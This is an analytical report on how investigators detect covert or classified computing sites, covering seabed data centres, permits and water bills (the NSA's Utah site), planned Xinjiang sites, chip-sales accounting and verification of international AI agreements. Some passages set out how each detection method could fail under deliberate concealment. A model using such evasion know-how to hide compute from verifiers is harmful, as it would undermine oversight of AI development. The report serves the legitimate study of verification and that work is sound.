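The site would be easier to hear. Its transformers would hum at twice the mains frequency, which is 100 or 120 hertz depending on the country. Teague and colleagues estimate the combined hum at 127 to 147 decibels at one metre, on the underwater scale, which uses a different reference level from the scale for air. They assume that an instrument could detect the tone at 75 decibels and that the level falls by 15 decibels for every tenfold increase in distance. The quietest hum would then be detectable at 3 kilometres and the loudest at about 60. Shallow water absorbs more sound than this rule assumes, so they estimate a detection range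 of 5 to 20 kilometres.

Even that range may be an overestimate, because it uses background noise from a deep-water site and coasts are generally noisier. It is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate, since the source level could also be wrong by 15 decibels in either direction, enough to change the distance tenfold under the same rule.

A listener would usually have to work inside the other state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the shore. The American network that tracked Soviet submarines over hundreds of kilometres relied on a deep layer of ocean that carries sound unusually far, and little sound from a site 35 metres down would reach that layer. Ships, wind farms, oil platforms and pumping stations also hum at the same frequencies as an underwater data centre, and a single offshore wind turbine is louder, at about 156 decibels. Teague and colleagues think confirming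 a data centre would probably take sonar pictures of the seabed, for example from a small robotic submarine, which an alert navy might well notice.

Satellites cannot see the finished site, since neither light nor radar returns a useful image from that depth. They are much more likely to detect it during construction. About 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps only 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables this site would need. Commercial ships broadcast their positions, and radar can find those that have switched off their transmitters. The capsules have to come from yards that can build large pressure vessels, and that industry is small enough to monitor by satellite. These methods fail if the state laid the cable before monitoring began or disguised the work as an ordinary commercial project.

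Unless the site has its own generator, the cable must also bring it 150 to 200 MW from a grid or power station on land, where the methods Reeves used would still apply.

Maintenance could also expose the site. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 H100s would stop about every half hour. Many such stops need no repair, but when a network connection is faulty, somebody often has to unplug or clean a part. Fewer than 1% of Natick's servers failed in two years, an eighth of the rate on land. However, those servers contained no GPUs, and a cleaner atmosphere does little for optical links. The owner would have to install a lot of spare equipment or keep sending ships, which Teague and colleagues think satellites would probably detect.

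Teague and colleagues conclude that a seabed site is possible for a rich state that cares more about secrecy than cost, but less likely than one underground or inside an ordinary-looking industrial building. Technicians can walk into a site on land, and building it requires no rare ships or shipyards. A land site may be easier to detect once it is running, because its heat has to leave through air shafts, pipes or fans, but they expect this to matter less than the difficulty of building under water unnoticed.

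## How records and witnesses reveal government computing sites

Instruments outside a site can detect its heat, sound and electricity use, but they can't identify the owner or the customer. Investigators usually learn who they are from paperwork and people. A data centre needs land, power, contractors, staff and often a water supply, and each of these tends to leave a document with somebody outside the project.

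### What each kind of record can reveal

Permits are often the most detailed source. The air permit for a site's diesel generators may also list its cooling towers, because American states regulate the droplets that drift from towers. Washington State Department of Ecology's *Approval Order No. 24AQ-E040*, which covers a data centre in Quincy, records that the operator installed six diesel generators and four cooling towers in 2007. It also gives the model of each, so a reader could look up the size of the towers without a satellite picture.

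The permit holder is usually the building's owner or operator, who may not be the one using the computers. However, the Washington State Department of Ecology's *Notice of Construction Approval Order*, a draft permit for a site in East Wenatchee, names T-Mobile as the tenant of one building.

For most sites, investigators have to combine several documents. To study Meta's Prometheus data centre, Epoch AI used land use maps, permits for gas turbines and pictures of cooling equipment, 404 Media reports. The main types of record have different strengths:

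| Record | What it can reveal | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit | Number and model of generators, sometimes of cooling towers | Who uses the computers |
| Building permit | Size, layout and date of the work | What the owner installs later |
| Water bill | Roughly how much heat leaves by evaporation | Heat that leaves in other ways |
| Grid filing | Capacity and date of the power connection | Actual load and type of computer |
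| Land deed, company register | Legal owner, its directors and address | The customer behind the owner |
| Tender | What a buyer wants | Whether the buyer got it |
| Job notice | Skills, security clearance, rough location | Which building |
| Leaked document or insider | Purpose and use | Whether the source is authentic and well informed |

A missing record is often weak evidence that a site doesn't exist. *Territorial Protocols*, Miller and Rearden's essay on data centres in northern Virginia, explains that until recently Loudoun County let companies build most of its data centres "by right", with no public hearing or board vote. An investigator who found no hearing on file would have learned almost nothing. A federal agency that builds on its own land is also exempt from much of local planning law.

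### The NSA's data centre in Utah

The National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the US Department of Defense that intercepts foreign communications, runs a large data centre at Camp Williams, a National Guard base south of Salt Lake City. The agency announced the building but kept the work inside secret, so this is a case of classified use rather than a covert site.

The NSA's Utah data center appeared in the federal budget before there was anything to photograph. *NSA Building Massive Data Center in Utah* (Schneier, 2009) quotes a news report that Congress had approved $181 million to start the project. Congressional records listed tens of millions of dollars for electrical work and utilities, $9.3 million for a vehicle inspection building and $6.8 million for fencing. A secure site that needs so much electrical work will probably hold many computers.

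More details emerged as the government looked for builders. The NSA published a notice of its contract for the site's utilities. According to Channel Daily News, the request for proposals described a 65 MW data centre with 100,000 square feet of computer floor, its own chiller plant, and stores of fuel and water. More than 200 people attended the ground-breaking in January 2011. NSA's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for $1.2 Billion Utah Data Center* (2011) calls the data centre the Department of Defense's largest project in the country at the time.

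Outsiders could work out much of the rest. Lux Ex Umbra's *Capacity of the Utah Data Center* (2013), a blog post, noticed that the NSA had described the 65 MW as "technical load to the raised floor". That phrase probably means IT power alone. The agency expected to need only 30 MW of it at opening. It also expected to use 1.7 million gallons of water a day at full load, and cooling towers typically lose about two gallons an hour for each "ton" of cooling:

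1,700,000 ÷ 24 ÷ 2 ≈ 35,000 tons

Photographs showed 36 tower cells, each with a fan 12 feet across, so each cell would provide about 1,000 tons of cooling. Lux Ex Umbra then added the power needed for cooling and other equipment, and estimated that the whole site would use 90 to 95 MW at its peak.

A ton of cooling is about 3.5 kilowatts, so 36,000 tons could remove around 127 MW of heat, at least a third more than the building's estimated peak power. The cooling equipment seems to have had plenty of spare capacity, as at Google's data centre in Omaha, or else the planners overestimated how much water it would use.

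### The fight over the water bills

Utah's Military Installation Development Authority, a state body, arranged for the small city of Bluffdale to annex the land, and the city sells the NSA its water. The NSA's water bills are therefore in the files of a local government subject to an open-records law.

When The Salt Lake Tribune asked for the NSA data center's water bills, the city of Bluffdale refused. In a letter quoted by Techdirt's *Utah State Records Committee Orders City Of Bluffdale To Reveal Data* (2014), the NSA warned that from the site's water use "one could ultimately determine the computing power and capabilities" there, and then work out how much intelligence it was collecting. Robert McMillan of Wired, also quoted there, thought this took "a pretty big leap of logic". The state records committee sided with the newspaper in March 2014. DatacenterDynamics' *Committee orders Bluffdale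 to release NSA data center water records* reports that committee member Ernest Rowley said the water belonged to the public.

The figures were far lower than expected. KSL's *New Utah NSA center requires 1.7M gallons of water daily to operate* had reported plans for 1,000 to 2,000 acre-feet a year, or 0.9 to 1.8 million gallons a day. The news agency AP reported on the first bills. Grist, an environmental news site working with The Salt Lake Tribune, later published the total for a recent year. Converted to daily averages, they compare as follows:

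| Period | Gallons a day |
|---|---|
| Official plans | 900,000 to 1,800,000 |
| July 2013, the highest month in the first bills | 200,000 |
| February 2014 | 100,000 |
| October 2024 to September 2025 | 345,000 |

James Bamford, who has written several books about the NSA, told AP in 2014 that the site was probably not fully running. He thought the engineers were unlikely to have misjudged how much water it would need, because the agency had built many data centres before. But more than a decade after opening, the site still uses only about a fifth to two-fifths of the planned amount, so the original estimate may well have been too high.

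Even official figures for the site conflict. In Standard-Examiner's *Thirsty data centers would have to report water use under Utah bill*, state lawmaker Jill Koford puts the NSA's use at more than 23 million gallons a year, while the utility records put it at 126 million. Koford's figure would fit the early bills better. FOX 13's *Bluffdale releases water bill for NSA data center* (2014) quotes the city manager saying the site averaged two to four million gallons a month.

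### From water to power

To test the NSA's warning, suppose that all the heat leaves by evaporation. The site would then use between 1.5 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, the physical minimum, and about 2 litres in a typical system. The 126 million gallons in the latest records are 477 million litres, which implies an average power of

477 million ÷ 2 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 27 MW

or about 36 MW at the lower rate. This is close to the 40 MW that Lux Ex Umbra expected the whole site to draw when it opened. The true figure could be higher if the NSA recycles water or cools without evaporation in winter, and lower if some of the water goes to other uses.

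The same calculation gives a misleading estimate of computing for July 2013. The bill for that month implies 16 to 21 MW, but the NSA couldn't use its computers at the time. The Wall Street Journal's *Meltdowns hobble NSA's massive data center*, published that October, attributed this to ten electrical failures in 13 months, citing project documents and unnamed officials. The water presumably went into testing, filling pipes and construction.

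Water use is also a poor way to compare sites. Meta's campus in Eagle Mountain, Utah, withdrew 35 million gallons in 2024, just over a quarter of the NSA's recent use. Yet it used over a million megawatt-hours of electricity that year, an average of at least 114 MW. The data-centre company Novva used only 3 million gallons at its West Jordan campus, two-thirds of it on landscaping. Its chief executive, Wes Swenson, estimates that evaporative cooling there would have taken about 250 million gallons.

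The NSA was therefore partly right. Outsiders can see that the site relies on cooling towers, so they can roughly estimate the site's power use from its water bills, but they can't tell from the bills what the computers do.

Reluctance to release such bills isn't a sign of military work either. In 2018, for example, Eagle Mountain agreed to keep Meta's monthly water use confidential and to alert the company whenever anyone asked for its records. A Utah law that took effect in July 2026 requires large data centres to report their water use but, according to the Utah Division of Water Rights' *Large Data Center Water Use Reporting*, exempts any that were already running or under construction.

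### Guesses about what is inside

The NSA published the site's power capacity, but a spokeswoman told NPR that its data storage capacity was classified (Michigan Public's *Amid Data Controversy, NSA Builds Its Biggest Data Farm* (2013)). Estimates of that storage capacity differ widely and are easiest to compare in exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes).

| Who made the estimate | Storage, in exabytes |
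|---|---|
| James Bamford | Up to a million or more |
| William Binney, a former NSA technical director | 5,000 |
| Brewster Kahle, founder of the Internet Archive | 12 |
| Lux Ex Umbra | 7 to 10 |
| Paul Vixie, an internet engineer | Less than 3 |

The more careful estimates start from physical limits. Adams, in *NSA center may hold less data than expected, blueprints show*, reports that Forbes obtained the building's plans and showed them to Kahle, who allowed for 10,000 racks at 1.2 million gigabytes each, or 12 exabytes in total. Lux Ex Umbra divided the 30 MW of initial IT power by the 4.2 MW that an exabyte of disk storage then needed, which gives about 7 exabytes, and found a similar figure from the floor area. That agreement supports the estimate, but both calculations assume that the halls are full of disks. Lux Ex Umbra calculates that the total could reach 25 exabytes if half the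 floor held tape instead. It would be much smaller if the racks held mostly processors for breaking codes.

Having worked for an organisation doesn't make someone a good witness about a building it opened after they left. Binney had held a senior post at the NSA and knew how the agency worked, but Binney's estimate is hundreds of times higher than the building's power and floor space seem to allow. In a 2012 legal declaration, Binney gave a far lower range, in multiples of ten exabytes.

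Reporters searched contractors' documents and job notices for clues about the data centre's work. The Salt Lake Tribune (2013) found documents indicating that the NSA would use a particular Cray supercomputer, but they did not show whether it would be in Utah or at the agency's headquarters in Maryland. One contractor was hiring in Utah for a "national security program" with an Army intelligence customer in Salt Lake City. The notice showed that such work existed in the area but did not link it to the data centre.

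The documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked in June 2013 were much more revealing. They included a court order for the phone records of every Verizon customer and described programmes that gathered emails and other data from internet companies. They gave people a good idea of what the agency collected and might store in Utah, which no study of the building could have done.

### Planned data centres in Xinjiang

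Investigators have less evidence in China. In July 2025, Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* drew on investment approvals, tender documents and company filings to describe a large group of projects in the country's western deserts. The developers planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips that companies cannot legally sell to China without a US licence.

Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* places most of the planned sites in Xinjiang and Qinghai. About 80,500 of the chips, or 70%, were for a single complex in Yiwu County, Xinjiang. With them, its computing capacity would almost equal that of the Huawei campus at Horinger in late 2026. By Patel and Nishball's figures for the H100, the complex would need 113 to 121 MW of IT power.

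Documents can show that someone planned a site, but developers seeking approval or investment have a reason to describe the best equipment they hope to get. Bloomberg therefore looked for actual construction and confirmed that a data centre was being built outside Yiwu, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. The article's headline overstates the findings, because Bloomberg did not find that anyone had secured the chips.

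Eight data-centre operators in Yiwu ignored or refused the reporters' interview requests, or agreed and then cancelled. The companies and officials would not explain how they planned to obtain the chips, and the project documents contain no explanation either, as the technology site The Decoder notes.

Bloomberg said it had no evidence that China had amassed 115,000 banned Nvidia chips or could do so, nor did it have evidence that the smaller numbers already in the country had gone to centralised sites. The American officials it consulted believed that some banned chips were in China but knew of no smuggling network able to deliver more than 100,000 to one place. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports Nvidia's reply that smuggled products are no basis for an efficient data centre.

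The officials' doubts deserve only some weight. None of the people familiar with the American investigations had known about the construction in Xinjiang, even though companies had described it in approvals and tenders that journalists could read. They might also have missed the supply of chips. Nvidia has a commercial interest in playing down smuggling.

Satellite pictures could rule out that the Yiwu complex is running all the planned chips if they showed it had no outlet for more than 100 MW of heat. Finding such an outlet would not prove the Nvidia chips were there, because the chips inside might be Huawei's or the racks might be half empty. Proof that the Nvidia chips had arrived would have to come from shipping or sales records, or from someone who had seen them. Counts of the world's chip production can also limit how many are unaccounted for.

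The investigation found no military customer. Bloomberg mentioned that the Yiwu complex could train models like those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that American officials worried about Beijing gaining a military advantage. That worry is a reason to investigate, but not evidence of who would use the site.

### Classified work in commercial buildings

The Utah site's owner was publicly known, but governments also run classified work in data centres that belong to cloud companies, which rent out computing over a network. Amazon has operated a cloud region, or group of data centres, for American Top Secret work since 2014 and another for Secret work since 2017. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for contracts worth up to $9 billion in total that cover every level of classification. The companies acknowledge that these regions exist but don't publish their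 addresses.

There is little reason for such a building to look unusual from outside. It needs the same racks, cooling and generators as any other, and a company that builds dozens of data centres saves money by repeating the design. The important differences are that its network has no connection to the public internet and its staff hold security clearances.

Miller and Rearden describe an Amazon building in Aldie, Virginia, that stands less than a hundred feet from a housing estate. Its vents are disguised as oversized factory windows to make the huge building less imposing to its neighbours. Miller and Rearden regard the region's data centres as part of the American war machine, but they offer no evidence that this one does military work. They also mention Amazon's GovCloud service, whose customers include NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, so a government customer need not be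 a military one.

Miller and Rearden count 277 working data centres in and around Loudoun County. Suppose, for illustration, that five of them handle classified work. If those five look the same as the others, any picture has a likelihood ratio of 1, and each building's chance of being one of the five stays at 5 in 277, or 1.8%, however carefully an analyst examines the pictures.

Contracts and job notices can narrow the search a little. A contract award may give the company, the agency and the value, but rarely a street address. A job notice for data-centre technicians with Top Secret clearance may name the town. An investigator would normally need an internal document or an inside witness to connect the work to one building.

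### Data centres on military bases

A data centre on military land can also be mainly commercial. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) names two companies that the Army selected in March for exclusive negotiations. Carlyle, an investment firm, would build on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and CyrusOne, a data-centre operator, on about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The companies would pay for and run the buildings, on 50-year leases according to Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026).

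The Washington Times (2026) reports that, in return, the Army would get a dedicated share of the computing for "AI-driven weapons systems and decision-making platforms". The rest would presumably go to commercial customers. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn puts the investment at about $2 billion per project and describes the Army's long-term aim as a campus combining commercial computing, sensitive military data and its own energy supply. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, $2 billion would pay for only about 50 MW of IT power, although the customers might buy the chips separately.

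More bases may follow. Cook (2026) reports in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* that the Army offered land at nine others in November, including Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Fort Hood in Texas. It wants companies to build power plants there, preferably with data centres beside them, and will reject proposals for a data centre alone. Each site must be able to restore its power within an hour if the grid fails and maintain it for at least 14 days.

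If these projects go ahead, a large data centre on an American base will be weaker evidence of military computing than it is now. Investigators will easily find the sites, since the Army has published their locations and several have a named developer. But they won't be able to see how much of each building the Army uses.

The American military still announces computing centres of its own. NSA's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for Computing Center* (2013) reported the start of work on one at Fort Meade, the agency's headquarters. A habit of announcing large sites makes a covert one somewhat less likely, but outsiders can count only the announced sites.

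### Would too many people know?

Another common objection to a secret data centre is that too many people would have to keep quiet. At the ground-breaking of the Utah project, for example, Senator Orrin Hatch predicted 5,000 to 10,000 jobs during construction, but only 100 to 200 permanent ones.

If each person has the same chance q of revealing the secret in a given year, and they all act independently, the chance of at least one leak among n people over t years is

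1 − (1 − q)ⁿᵗ

Nobody knows q, the chance that any one person leaks the secret in a given year, but suppose it is 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one leak is then 95% with 10,000 builders over three years, and 18% with 200 staff over ten years. If q is 1 in 100,000, those figures fall to 26% and 2%. The objection that someone would have leaked the secret therefore depends quite heavily on how loyal or frightened people are, as well as on how many of them there are.

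The risk of exposure also depends on what each person knows. An electrician who installs a large substation knows that the building will use a lot of power, but may not know who the customer is. If the building's existence is secret, thousands of people could expose it. If only its function is secret, most of the builders may believe the cover story and have nothing to reveal. If a commercial data centre is used for classified work, very few people might know.

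The leaks about Utah fit this pattern. Project officials told The Wall Street Journal about the electrical failures, and somebody gave Forbes the plans, but the NSA had already announced the building. The secret programmes took longer to come out. PRISM, one of the largest, involved major internet companies and had been running since 2007 when Snowden exposed it in 2013.

Some secrets have survived much longer. By early 1945 about 9,000 people worked for the British codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park and its outstations, where engineers had installed some of the first electronic computers. Most of the British public learned about the codebreaking only in 1974. But the Soviet Union knew about it during the war because John Cairncross, a member of staff, was passing it documents. The case suggests that somebody will talk, as the objection claims, but that the public may not hear about it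 for decades.

An American example more closely resembles a disguised data centre. In August 1994 the Senate's intelligence committee disclosed that the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites, was building a headquarters near Dulles airport in Virginia for more than $300 million. The site covered about a million square feet and was in full view, but it had attracted little curiosity. It was an ordinary office complex, and the cover story gave it a plausible owner, the defence contractor Rockwell.

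These cases show that large secrets can last, but not how often they do. Nobody can count the secrets that have never come out, and people remember the ones that lasted for decades better than the many that came out within months. Bletchley's staff also worked under wartime discipline and had no smartphones. Today there are more cameras and more ways to leak, so the lack of leaks from thousands of builders is real evidence against a hidden gigawatt campus, but much weaker evidence against a few racks of classified work in a building that everybody can see.

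## How much computing could be hidden

Even if nobody talks, a secret data centre needs chips, and somebody has to make them. Few companies produce advanced AI chips, and most of their output goes to a handful of well-known buyers. Comparing total sales with what those buyers own gives a rough limit on what a hidden site could contain:

unexplained chips = chips sold − chips with a known owner

An analyst can do this sum without knowing where the site is. The limit is the same for a site in a bunker, on the seabed or in an ordinary warehouse, because hiding a site doesn't change how many chips exist.

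### Few makers and few buyers

Koopmanschap and Barten describe how concentrated the industry is. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a covert factory for advanced AI chips today, because it would have to be too large and complex.

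There are also few large buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

### The account for the end of 2025

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's ownership data to estimate how much computing could be hidden. Of the 20.2 million chips produced, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, which left 4.5 million untraced. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder too, leaving "on the order of a million" chips unaccounted for, and they treat that number as an approximate limit on the largest hidden cluster.

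The figures are almost certainly in H100 equivalents (H100e), although the units are called chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100e, or roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The number of physical chips is smaller. In September 2025, Stargate Abilene had about 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, equal to some 250,000 H100e. At that ratio, a million H100e would be 400,000 chips.

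The 15.7 million can be rebuilt from Epoch AI's separate estimates:

| Owner | H100e at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 million |
| CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing | 0.85 million |
| xAI | 0.55 million |
| Chinese companies, through official channels | 1.12 million |
| Everyone else | 3.36 million |

The first three rows add up to 15.7 million. The step from the remaining 4.5 million down to one million is a guess that Koopmanschap and Barten don't explain. They also write that "hundreds of thousands to millions" of chips have no known owner.

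Much of the remainder probably has an ordinary explanation. Epoch AI lists the likely owners as dozens of smaller cloud companies, national AI projects outside the United States, businesses that buy their own chips, and research organisations such as the US national laboratories. Tesla alone reported having the equivalent of 120,000 H100 chips in September 2025.

A more serious weakness is that most of the account does not compare two independent counts. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales mainly from its revenue, then divides them by each customer's estimated share of that revenue, such as 21% for Microsoft and about 13% for Meta in 2025. It assigns all of Google's and Amazon's own chips to those companies. If 200,000 of Microsoft's chips had gone to a secret government site, the account would still list them as Microsoft's and show no gap. The estimates for xAI and CoreWeave are better because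 they rely largely on the companies' data centre capacity.

The margin of error is also wide. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two. The error in the world total is probably smaller, but an error of only 5% would be as large as the unexplained million. As with regional electricity totals, subtraction works poorly when the remainder is no bigger than the possible error.

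### Growth in 2026

The account is also nearly a year old. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing capacity grew 2.6 times over the same period. At that rate, the 20.2 million H100e at the end of 2025 would become about 52 million by the end of 2026. If the unexplained share stayed at about 5%, it would grow from one million H100e to 2.6 million.

The figures are changing fast. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. That quarter's output, equivalent to 2 million H100s, was twice the amount that Koopmanschap and Barten expected to remain unexplained worldwide.

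Customs records show roughly where the chips went. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The Chinese share is nearly twice the 5% or so that Chinese companies had bought officially by the end of 2025. Smuggling may explain part of the difference, but the two figures cover different periods, and the first counts capacity by location while the second counts it by owner.

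### What the limit leaves out

The largest omission is secret use of chips whose owner is known. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks chips by owner rather than user, and counts rented computing under the cloud company that provides it. Any AI chips in Amazon's regions for Secret and Top Secret work would therefore count as Amazon's. If the five largest owners set aside 1% of their chips for classified customers, those chips would total 143,000 H100e, or about 116 MW of IT power at Abilene's efficiency, and none of them would be in the unexplained remainder.

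The sales total includes smuggled chips, but lists them under the wrong owner. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines two estimates. One starts from the nearly 300,000 H100e that prosecutors and journalists allege were diverted, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each might sell. The main unknown is what share of smuggling is detected, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%.

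Epoch AI assumes that none of these chips came from the biggest customers, so most of them are presumably counted in the "everyone else" row, where they would make up about a fifth of the 3.36 million H100e. Tracing these chips to their first buyer would not reveal where they are now.

Comparing the number of chips a company imported with the number found at its sites can reveal a gap worth investigating. According to reporting cited by Epoch AI, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. Nobody has publicly established where the other 50,000 or so went.

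Smuggled chips need not be in one place. Sellers in China described orders ranging from dozens of chips to a few thousand. The officials whom Bloomberg consulted about the planned data centres in Xinjiang knew of no network able to deliver more than 100,000 to a single site. Later allegations make that somewhat less reassuring. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, or roughly 80,000 chips, through one front company. But the indictment explicitly claims only that about a fifth of that value reached China, and it describes a network of brokers in between.

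The total leaves out some hardware. Epoch AI counts chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but not from smaller designers such as Cerebras and Groq. Its data begin in 2022 for Nvidia and later for the others. The missing older chips probably matter little, because sales have grown so fast that the last two years' output makes up most of the world's capacity. Huawei's chips are included, but Epoch AI assigns them to Chinese customers as a whole, a group that could include the military.

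Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. This is reasonable for an agreement about advanced AI, but a military data centre may do other work. A building like the NSA's in Utah could be full of disks and ordinary processors that the account would not include.

### Sites of different sizes

A million H100e in one place would need about 810 MW of IT power at Abilene's efficiency, almost as much as Abilene uses. The heat and power supply would make such a site very hard to hide, even if the chip count allowed for one. The chip count is more useful for setting an upper limit on the total computing across many smaller sites, which a physical search may miss.

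Koopmanschap and Barten consider four sizes of data centre. The largest, 100,000 H100e, is now modest by commercial standards. xAI's Colossus 1 was the world's largest AI data centre at that size in September 2024, but the record has doubled every seven months since then, according to Epoch AI.

| Computing | Power | Cooling equipment they expect | Data centres worldwide with at least that power |
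|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | About 100 MW | Not described separately, presumably the same as for 10,000 on a larger scale | No estimate |
| 10,000 H100e | About 10 MW | Rows of tall cooling towers on the ground, or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100e | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 335 to 30,000 |
| 100 H100e | About 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers beside a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

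The counts in the last column come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, which had no estimate for 1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten infer a range of 1,325 to 30,000 from the rows above and below. The lower end of that range should be 335, because there may be as few as 335 larger sites.

Smaller sites use more ordinary equipment. Packaged air-conditioning units of the kind that could cool 100 H100e appear on 43% of American commercial buildings. A load of 0.1 MW could also go unnoticed among the country's millions of commercial electricity customers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nothing visible from outside would distinguish a site this small.

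Their contrast between 10,000 and 1,000 H100e is less convincing. They call towers on a small building anomalous because only 3% of such buildings have one, but call chillers unremarkable even though only 3% of American commercial buildings have a central chiller. The United States has 5.9 million commercial buildings, so 3% is about 177,000, far too many to investigate either way. The larger site would stand out because of the amount of cooling equipment relative to the size of the building.

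The type of equipment is also less predictable than they suggest, since much larger sites such as Abilene use air-cooled chillers. Searching only for the equipment they describe could therefore miss a site of 10,000 H100e.

Such a site might also draw less than 10 MW. At Abilene's current efficiency, 10,000 H100e need about 8 MW, which is within the 3.2 to 10 MW range that Clymer's classifier test left out.

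Better chips will widen this gap. Epoch AI estimated that Abilene had 590 MW of IT power and about 510,000 H100e in March 2026, or 116 MW per 100,000 H100e. By December its estimates implied 81 MW for the same amount of computing. Revised estimates may account for part of the drop, but if chips keep improving, a search that finds every site above 10 MW will miss more computing each year.

### When the owner hides the site

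Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, with active concealment, hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e "cannot be ruled out". They base this on finding a way each detection method could fail, and they acknowledge that the range of possibilities under concealment is very uncertain.

The finding means that the available methods would not always detect such a site, but it is not evidence that any exist. A single method can fail for many reasons, but a site of 100,000 H100e would have to avoid exposure through its chips, power, heat, construction and staff at the same time.

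### A covert project in 2029

The AI Futures Project instead asks how many chips a state could divert. Its 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes how the American and Chinese governments might agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100e at the start of 2029, when the world has about 200 million. That is 0.25% of the total, or 0.5% of the roughly 100 million H100e then in use for AI research and development. At Abilene's present efficiency, the project would need about 400 MW of IT power, though chips made in 2029 would presumably need less.

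The model behind the scenario assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement, and that both China's diversion and US enforcement are competent. The group estimates, with an 80% interval, that China could then obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Out of 200 million H100e, that is between 200,000 and 2.8 million. The median is about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that somebody later detects the project.

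"Unambiguous evidence" is a demanding standard. The United States might have strong suspicions long before it had proof, but suspicions don't count as detection in the estimate. The group also thinks inspectors would very likely discover a project of 500,000 H100e eventually. It is very confident that they would do so by 2040, though partly because the scenario includes reliable lie detectors and new ways of monitoring AI without exposing commercial secrets. It is less sure without these tools, and many of the team disagreed about covert projects while writing.

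Koopmanschap and Barten's million chips are about 5% of the total in their account, several times the largest share in this interval. The two figures are compatible because the million counts all the chips that outsiders could not explain using public information, and most of those probably belong to ordinary companies. The interval covers only what one determined state might manage to take while a rival was watching.

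The group expects a covert project to fall behind because it would have little computing. Critics of the scenario reply that someone might discover a much more efficient way to train AI, which would make a small hidden stock of chips dangerous. This is partly why the plan restricts new algorithms more tightly than new chips. An algorithm can leak to a hidden project without the manufacturing and delivery that chips require.

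These figures describe chips that mostly don't exist yet and an agreement nobody has signed, so they aren't evidence about 2026. They are useful mainly because they suggest that even specialists who take covert projects seriously expect such projects to hold a very small share of the world's computing.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Some researchers who study how to verify AI agreements would rather track chips than search for data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that covert data centres may be hard to detect, and that a state might not need a large one because developers are learning to spread a training run across many sites. It also favours tracking chips because they are closer to what an agreement would regulate and come from a supply chain narrow enough to monitor. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have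 to watch sites with as few as 5,000 chips, about half the size that satellites have a good record of finding.

Inspectors first establish where the existing chips are, then make sure that none of them leaves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that governments locate the chips by collecting several years of sales records from chip designers and from server makers such as Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro. To keep track of them after that, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. This would need no new technology, but the state would have to let the inspectors in.

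Future chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signed messages from servers at known places, and the delay before its reply would show the maximum distance to it. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. That would establish the chip's region without revealing which building it is in. But anyone who extracted the secret key that the chip uses to sign its replies could fake its location.

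Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would need to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began. Those chips would matter less as the world's computing capacity grew. If capacity kept growing 2.6 times a year, they would make up only about 15% of the total after two years. Untracked chips could still be dangerous if building a dangerous system came to require less computing.

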